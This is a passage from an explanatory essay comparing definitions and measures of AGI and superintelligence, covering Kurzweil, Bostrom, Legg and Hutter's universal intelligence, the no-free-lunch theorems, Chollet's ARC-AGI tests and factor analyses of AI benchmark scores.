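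The forecast depends mainly on the computing trend and hardly at all on the definition of AGI. An educated adult and a great poet have brains with roughly the same computing power, so we can't use the chart to predict which of them AI will match in 2029. The standard could therefore change while the date stayed the same. The date could still be right. Kurzweil chose 2029 when most experts expected human-level AI to take far longer, and many have since moved towards his view. But if he is right, that will be better evidence for his general expectation of fast progress than for this calculation.

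### Bostrom's definition of superintelligence

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence must be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and it did not have to be conscious.

Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, although they can do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not single intellects and that they are worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

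Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes chess programs, however strong, because they excel in only one field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he gave two reasons why Deep Blue did not qualify: it was smart in only one narrow domain, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. The second reason no longer applies to the best chess programs, but the first still does. Bostrom repeated the point about narrowness in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using another chess program, Fritz, as the example.

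In his 2003 paper, Bostrom said that "domain-specific" superintelligences are worth studying, but he concentrated on general ones. He thought a general superintelligence would be able to make its own plans, and that we should therefore think of it as an independent agent and not only as a tool.

The 2014 definition is slightly different. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online notes on the book, quotes it as requiring an intellect to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This wording does not specify which humans. Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of the book, quotes another passage that requires an intellect to outperform "the best current human minds", but only across "many very general cognitive domains". An AI far better than the average adult at everything, but no better than leading specialists, could meet the first standard but would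 fail the second. According to Wilks, Bostrom conceded that his definition was vague.

Bostrom has used a lower standard for human-level AI. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* includes a definition from a survey of experts that he and Vincent Müller published in 2014. The survey asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term AGI because they did not want experts to associate the survey with a particular group or opinion.

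### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. The summary in *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the reading group, defines them as follows:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at problems that can be split into parts.
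- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Bostrom compares its advantage over us with our advantage over other animals.

A mind running 10,000 times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* gives the example of an intelligence that works out general relativity within an hour of first thinking about it. But speed alone would not change which problems a mind finds easy or hard. A sped-up copy of someone with no talent for music might write thousands of poor songs in an afternoon. To reach Bostrom's standard in virtually every domain, it would have to use the extra time to learn or improve itself.

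Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community as they are, but he did not rule out collective superintelligence. A much better organised group, made up of faster or more numerous minds, might act as a single intellect and have no major weaknesses.

Such a group would still face limits. *Superintelligence 5* points out that someone who worked ten times faster could find a fact online in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching would be only a little faster than one. The guide concludes that extra speed can usually do anything extra people can, though a group may benefit from its members' different knowledge. One reader argued in the comments that adding scientists has produced almost no extra major discoveries, and blamed poor organisation. Another replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. Both explanations suggest that more minds are not enough, though neither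 rules out collective superintelligence.

Bostrom argued that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but that each could eventually create the others. A speed superintelligence, for example, might spend a thousand subjective years designing a better mind. On this view, a system not yet superior in every field could become so later, and a test of its present abilities could miss that potential.

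#### Bostrom on current AI

In September 2025, Bostrom told the London Standard that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI and that he was impressed by how fast AI had developed (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). According to the headline of Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he also thinks the most advanced models are starting to become situationally aware and capable of strategic thinking. Situational awareness here means, roughly, that a model can recognise what it is and its circumstances. These are particular abilities, so the remark does not imply that current models meet his definition of superintelligence.

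Bostrom has also become less interested in exact definitions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely, because his argument about when to launch them does not depend on exactly where one ends and the other begins. He also allows that there may be no single moment of launch, only a series of gradual advances. Leaving the terms imprecise is reasonable in a paper about timing, but it would not help someone decide whether a particular system was superintelligent.

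### Comparing the two

Kurzweil's AGI has to match people, while Bostrom's superintelligence has to be far better than them. The definitions also differ in what they count, which people they use for comparison and how many weaknesses they allow.

| Definition | Tasks or domains | Which humans | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full range of human intelligence | Not specified | None |
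| Kurzweil, 2024 | Any cognitive task | An educated human | None |
| Kurzweil, 2025 | Every field | An expert in each field | None |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | A few |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Not specified | A few |

Tasks are a stricter test than domains. Law is one domain but contains thousands of tasks. An AI could be a better lawyer than any human overall and still be very bad at one of those tasks, such as telling when a witness is joking. That failure might not matter under Bostrom's definitions, but it would rule out AGI under Kurzweil's 2024 wording. The phrase "of interest" makes Bostrom's definitions looser still, since people can disagree about which domains are interesting.

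The human benchmark Kurzweil uses for AI is now closer to Bostrom's. An AI that matched an expert in every field would have a combination of abilities that no person has, and it might need only a modest improvement to outdo the experts too. Bostrom expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be short. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 book still separates the two stages, with AI passing human levels by 2030 and becoming "superintelligent" during the following decade.

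Allowing a few exceptions can make a standard for AGI much easier to meet. If an AI has a 99% chance of matching people on each of 200 tasks, and its results on the tasks are independent, its chance of matching them on all 200 is only about 13%. If "virtually all" means at least 190 of the 200, its chance is over 99.9%. Real weaknesses would probably not be independent, so these figures would not apply, but a standard with no exceptions always depends on the weakest ability. Kurzweil presumably would not withhold the name AGI because of one trivial failure, but it is unclear from his wording how many failures he would accept.

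None of the five definitions explicitly requires AI to learn new tasks, though they may imply it. An educated person can learn an unfamiliar card game, so an AI that could do "any cognitive task" such a person can do should be able to learn it too. Bostrom's requirement of scientific creativity also seems to call for more than a large stock of existing skills. He was more direct in 2011, when he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AGI as operating "across many novel contexts" that nobody could predict.

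Neither man's definition depends on *g*, and we could apply either one even if only one AI existed. Bostrom's 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later book, describes intelligence as a "panoply of cognitive capacities", which is compatible with many separate abilities. Kurzweil's forecast comes closer than his definitions to treating intelligence as one thing, because he uses a single number, calculations per second, to predict when AI will have the whole range of human abilities. But even if enough computing power made every ability possible, they might not all arrive in the same year.

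## Defining generality by formula and by learning new tasks

Kurzweil and Bostrom both define their targets by comparison with people. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to a single machine without comparing it with people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a formula. Chollet later proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of how good it already is at old ones. Neither definition uses the general factor, which is defined only for a group.

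### Universal intelligence

For Legg and Hutter, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. Its environment could be a game, a maze or a job. At every step the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, then acts. Nobody explains the goal, so the agent has to work out what brings rewards. In one of their examples, it guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a dollar each time it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. A good agent will eventually notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

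The formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
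- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter could not weight every environment equally, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

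Deep Blue would get a very low score. It collects nearly the full reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner would score higher. The learner in their example keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after each observation, then takes the best one nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. It would play chess very badly but would pick up simple patterns in many other environments. A high score requires breadth and also adaptability, since the agent has to discover what each environment rewards.

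AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simple ones and to those that fit what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. K cannot be computed exactly either, so nobody can calculate an agent's true score. Legg and Veness (2011) nevertheless tried to turn the formula into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

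### How the weights can decide the winner

The invented example below has only three environments. The specialist plays perfect chess and does nothing else, while the generalist is fair at two simple games and poor at chess. (Real environments would need far longer programs than these.)

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
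| Coin game | 0 | 0.6 | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/32 (5 bits) |
| Maze | 0 | 0.5 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/64 (6 bits) |
| Chess | 1 | 0.1 | 1/64 (6 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |

On machine A, the generalist scores 0.6/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.21, and the specialist scores 1/64, or about 0.016. On machine B, the same generalist scores only about 0.08 and the same specialist scores 0.5.

The two machines differ as programming languages do. In most languages it takes more code to describe chess than a coin game, but in a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be the simplest environment of all. To define K, Legg and Hutter have to pick a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. They considered the choice fairly harmless because any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to every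 complexity, and they expected this number to be small for reasonable machines.

A fixed difference of, say, 100 bits hardly matters when we measure the complexity of a very long file, but it changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰, because each bit doubles or halves the weight.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. In one of their constructions, the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. The action that AIXI would take leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and every other action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always as high as possible. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI built to suit an ordinary machine scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different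 action scores at least 0.999. They also proved that every computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score if the machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter called the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

#### Replies to the objection

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, so it is not enough to reject these machines as rigged and call for a natural one. One suggestion is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short translation programs. Leike and Hutter answer that someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

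Their own figures suggest that the rule would not exclude much anyway. They describe machines on which AIXI expects hell if it ever departs from some fixed routine, so it sticks to the routine unless it already expects very little reward. If "very little" means less than a thousandth of the maximum, such a machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. An ordinary machine can also imitate such a machine with a fairly short program when the routine is simple.

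*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers another reply, that the choice of machine matters only when data are scarce. With enough observations, predictions come out the same on any machine, and they would do so sooner if we supplied existing scientific knowledge at the start. This reply works well for prediction, where the evidence arrives whatever we predict, but less well for an agent that has to act. If AIXI wrongly expects hell behind a door, it never opens the door and so never discovers its mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI cannot have the kind of guarantee that makes prediction safe. More data would not fix the intelligence score either, because its weights are set before the test begins.

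Researchers are still searching for natural machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives what it calls a partial answer: if some class of machines is especially good for learning from data, it cannot be a class that allows arbitrary weights. This narrows the search but does not identify a particular machine.

#### How Google DeepMind uses the measure

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI. Genewein and colleagues use universal intelligence to support the idea of a continuum, with human-level AGI lower down, superintelligence above it and AIXI at the end. They call their use of the score "not literal". They also accept that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to win only if the set is broad enough and both systems have the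 same training data.

Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest addressing this by collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it, so that real-world data in effect determines the weights. They also consider limiting the tasks to those of current or future human interest, although AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit.

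Their working definitions return to comparison with humans. They define AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. These definitions are more usable than the formula, but they lose the independence from human comparison that made universal intelligence attractive.

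### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show that if all problems are weighted equally, no method does better than another on average. David Wolpert proved them in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, and Goldfeder and colleagues cited them against the idea of general intelligence. If every possible rule connecting questions with answers is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on questions they have not yet seen. Similarly, methods that search for the best solution to a problem do equally well after the same number of tries, averaged over all possible problems, as long as they never try the same solution twice.

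For example, suppose all 16 four-digit strings of 0s and 1s are equally likely, and a learner who has seen 111 has to guess the fourth digit. The string is as likely to be 1110 as 1111, so guessing "the same again" is right half the time, as is guessing "the opposite" or tossing a coin. The same is true after any other three digits, so nobody in such a world could learn anything from experience.

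So the theorems rule out a learning method that beats the others on average without assuming anything about the problems it will face, but one method can still beat the others in a world with patterns. For example, if the last digit matched the previous three 80% of the time, predicting "the same again" would be right 80% of the time and predicting "the opposite" only 20%.

Patterned problems are also a tiny minority of the problems the theorems average over. Of all possible strings of 1,000 binary digits, fewer than one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself, so an average over all strings is almost entirely an average over noise. The tasks people care about, such as translating a letter or diagnosing an illness, are full of regularities a learner can use, so a system could be much better than its rivals at all of them without contradicting the theorems.

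The theorems don't apply to universal intelligence either, because it weights problems unequally. If all problems counted equally, no learner would be better than any other. But unequal weights bring back Leike and Hutter's objection, because somebody has to decide which problems count for more.

This is less of a problem for a definition of AGI than it sounds, because we can choose the tasks openly and explain why. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a model's expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks, without assuming that a single thing called intelligence lies behind it. They warn that the average alone can mislead, because a model that fails only at trivial tasks could have the same average as one that fails only at the hardest. They would therefore also measure how success changes as tasks get harder.

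### LeCun, Hassabis and human generality

LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about general intelligence in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that people are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems we cannot imagine, and he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" (Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025)). Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*) and drew the distinction between general and universal intelligence discussed earlier.

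LeCun is right about the number of problems. A rule that gives a yes or no for every possible setting of 60 on–off switches takes about 10¹⁸ entries to write out in full, far more than the human brain has connections between neurons. Almost none of the possible rules can be written much more briefly, so no brain could learn more than a minute fraction of them. But nearly all of them are noise of the kind that dominates the no-free-lunch average, and nobody will ever need to learn one. If we count only problems with some pattern that matters to us, Hassabis has the better argument.

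His argument only partly succeeds, because some useful, patterned problems are also beyond us. DeepMind's own AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes far better than any person can. Human intelligence is still general compared with a calculator's, as LeCun's critics say, according to Fast Company.

LeCun concluded that AI companies should work on specific, valuable uses. His later paper with Goldfeder and colleagues proposed "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a better goal than AGI (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept*). The word "adaptable" brings him closer to Chollet, who had based his definition entirely on learning.

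### Chollet's definition and its tests

Chollet's 2019 paper defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. Roughly, Chollet takes how far each task goes beyond what the system has already encountered and divides it by the sum of the system's built-in knowledge and its practice.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game. Both start with 10 units of built-in knowledge, and each hand they play counts as 1 unit of practice. The first program needs 10 hands and the second needs 1,000, so their totals are 20 and 1,010 units. By this measure, the first is about 50 times as intelligent at this task.

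Legg and Hutter's formula does not adjust for knowledge in this way. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score close to the maximum just by memorising what AIXI would do over a long enough initial period. In Chollet's terms, the memorised actions would be built-in knowledge, and the agent would get almost no credit for them.

In 2019 Chollet also published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by brute-force search. OpenAI trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, and in late 2024 the model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (ARC Prize's *OpenAI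 o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*).

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, then released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. The best models scored 3% in May 2025 (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%.

#### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win, over increasingly hard levels. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. If people typically finish a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)²,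 or 25%, for that level.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so the figure does not mean that every person can solve every game. The human standard for each level comes only from people who completed it, so it is somewhat higher than a typical person's performance.

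At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need, and a model that finished every level at that limit would still score about 4%. The launch models must therefore have failed to finish most levels. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
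| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

ARC Prize lists the two November scores without saying which setup was used. They presumably come from the adapted setup, because GPT-6 Astra's score in the same list matches its adapted score.

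The setups differ in what a model retains between moves. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps its private reasoning and condenses long histories so the model can continue to use them (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). ARC Prize added this option after a dispute in July, when OpenAI reported in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that keeping the reasoning made a large difference. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard method for all models to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

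Memory seems to explain most of the gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even at its lowest reasoning setting, but only 62.7% in the standard setup at its highest (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with the people in the trials, who could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. But knowing what to write down is also a skill, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with notes alone.

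### Adaptability or preparation?

There is good evidence that training had prepared models for the earlier ARC tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a check on Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt represented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC's colour code does. The foundation believes that frontier models had trained on large amounts of similar material, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times.

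High scores on the old puzzles do not guarantee success at the new games. In November 2026 the model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize). It may have had a lot of practice with grid puzzles, but the games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles do not. The gap alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

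Memorising the published games would not be enough for a high score on ARC-AGI-3. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately different. ARC Prize hired researchers to build aids around three public games, then tried the aids on the rest of the public set. With one aid, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. GPT-6 Astra did well across the private games without any aids written for them, so it must have worked out many of the rules while playing. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

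Developers could still have prepared a model more subtly, by training it on thousands of invented games in the same style, which would make the private games more familiar to it than to a person. The foundation counts this as overfitting, which means doing well on a test for reasons that don't carry over to anything else, but it cannot inspect the companies' training data. People who have played many puzzle games also have an advantage. But Chollet's definition divides by all of a system's knowledge and practice, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken inside each game. Astra could therefore outscore people and still be a far less efficient learner once its training is included.

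The score does not account for cost, which is another kind of efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). That seems right. The scores are strong evidence that the best models can now learn unfamiliar games of this type, which no model could do in March, but much weaker evidence that they can learn a new job or a new science. Dhar and colleagues found that earlier models' ARC scores did not closely match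 people's preferences between chatbots. But those preferences partly reflect style, so the mismatch does not show that ARC measured the wrong thing.

The next version of the test could help separate adaptability from preparation if the foundation tries it on models whose developers had no chance to prepare for the new format. Even then, a low score would be hard to interpret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the test's designers look for tasks that current models fail. A fairer test of adaptability would use new tasks that people chose without first checking how well AI could do them.

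## Whether AI test scores reduce to one factor

The ARC tests measure how well a single model learns. To find out whether skill at one task goes with skill at others, as it does in people, researchers have to compare many models. They use Spearman's method, with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then correlate the columns and calculate a general factor.

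The substitution is not exact. It is less clear what counts as one model than what counts as one person, because a company may offer the same model with several settings for how long it reasons, and amateurs publish thousands of slightly altered copies of models that anyone can download. A column can be a whole benchmark or only part of one. The models are also not a random sample, since most developers were trying to beat earlier models.

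Nearly every study has found positive correlations between test scores and a large first factor. Researchers disagree about how many other factors there are and how much of the first would remain after accounting for newer and bigger models being better at almost everything.

### The first studies

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, one of which they called comprehension. Because the study had almost as many tasks as models, a few extra models could easily have changed the result. The same year, David Ilić analysed 1,232 models and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance.

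Large samples have their own problem, because many of the models in them are near-copies. Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac addressed this in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, a reworked version of the study. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. They removed near-duplicates, then dropped models that had similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose total is the usual measure of its size), which left 591. Two larger samples, with looser rules about duplicates, gave very similar results.

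Ilić and Gignac chose 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in the CHC model: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The scores all correlated positively, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A narrower factor combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. Larger models tended to score higher on both factors, but with diminishing returns.

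Gignac had argued in earlier work that intelligence means being able to do new tasks, and that language models might only have "artificial achievement", or skill at things they have already learned. Ilić and Gignac therefore called the result "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was mainly intelligence or achievement.

The earlier work also proposed using "AGI" for the pattern of positive correlations itself, regardless of how high the scores are. Under that definition, a group of very weak models could have AGI. This definition consistently extends the psychologists' idea to machines, but it has little to do with matching human performance, so evidence for one kind of AGI is not evidence for the other.

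### Thousands of small models

Two of the later studies used Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested downloadable models and stopped taking entries in March 2025. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 of these models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on which earlier models had done poorly. One task is to detect sarcasm, and another is to work out what shape a piece of code would draw. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaged 0.64. Kearns extracted five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared.

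Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size. In one analysis, Kearns predicted each task score from the model's size and then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the correlations had been equal, the first principal component's share of the variance would have dropped from about 66% to 51%. Size explains some of the pattern, but models of the same size still tend to be good or bad at many tasks together.

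The thesis also reports a steeper fall in the largest factor's share, from 72% to 41%, but this came from rescaling the scores, not from removing the effect of size. Kearns rescaled the scores so that gains near the top or bottom of the range counted for more. On questions with four possible answers, for example, an improvement from 85% to 95% counted more than twice as much as one from 50% to 60%. The 41% figure comes from a calculation that both rescaled the scores and added size, but the share was also 41% when Kearns rescaled the scores without adding size.

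Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the same leaderboard to compare six possible structures they had specified in advance. They checked how well each structure explained the right and wrong answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They also tested how well each one predicted answers they had held back, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

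| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

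The most flexible structure, in the last row, fits best but predicts badly, which suggests that it is fitting noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the structure in the row above, which has a general factor and an extra factor for each benchmark. The separate factors in the first row predict just as well, so the case for a general factor rests on how well the structures fit the data. The separate factors fit much worse because they don't account for the correlations between scores on different benchmarks.

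A good fit also may not mean that the benchmark factors correspond to real abilities. Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions between benchmarks, so that a "mathematics" factor might cover a random mixture of questions, and the flexible structures still fitted well.

The general factor rose steadily with model size, but most of the benchmark factors did not. The instruction-following factor depended much more on how developers tuned a model after its main training. So even in a group of models with a strong general factor, developers could improve one skill without making a model bigger.

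### Krakauer and the effect of time

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute studied a much smaller group of better-known models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. His full table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to releases in late 2025. More than half of its cells are empty, because the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out and developers rarely run the older ones on new models. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, and 14 of those came out between March 2023 and September 2024.

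The five benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores, compared with the usual 40–60% for human test scores.

Some of this correlation must come from time. In a class of ten- and thirteen-year-olds, spelling and arithmetic would correlate because the older children were better at both, even if the two skills were unrelated among children of the same age. Spearman adjusted his pupils' ranks for age, and Krakauer made a similar adjustment for models' release dates. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and measured how far above or below the line each model was. These differences can then be used to test whether a model that is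 good at mathematics for its date is also good at programming for its date.

Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. Two benchmarks at those extremes would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58, even if they had only the date in common. But removing the trend with release date left all ten correlations between benchmarks positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance.

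These results are consistent. If the date accounts for 60% of the variance in every benchmark, and the remaining parts correlate at 0.71, the original scores should correlate at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.71, or about 0.88. The first component would then explain about 91% of the variance, close to the 90% that Krakauer found. The time trend therefore makes the general factor look bigger, but most of the factor remains when the trend is removed. Some of what remains probably reflects model size, because companies often release large and small models on the same day.

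#### The reported decline

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a decline over time in the factor's share of the variance. On four of the benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. Krakauer suggests that developers had begun to specialise, and that models trained to reason at length before answering added a second dimension of ability.

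The 64% figure is almost worthless as evidence, because with random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test and calls the second dimension suggestive.

The evidence for the earlier part of the decline is slightly better. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77%, but this compares two groups of only seven models each. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks, their scores have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations even if the models have not become more specialised.

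#### Negative correlations and trade-offs

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. That would support Gopnik's view that abilities compete.

However, subtracting the general factor produces negative correlations by itself. The factor gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its general level on some benchmarks must therefore be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation about −1/4 whether or not any abilities compete, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

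Competition mathematics scores still correlated with graduate-level science scores at 0.59, and school arithmetic scores with programming scores at 0.53. This could mean that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate skills, though 19 models are too few to be confident of this.

### Zhu's two tests

The other main source of data is Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on leading models from many developers. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed its results for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the total variance and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They took this as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

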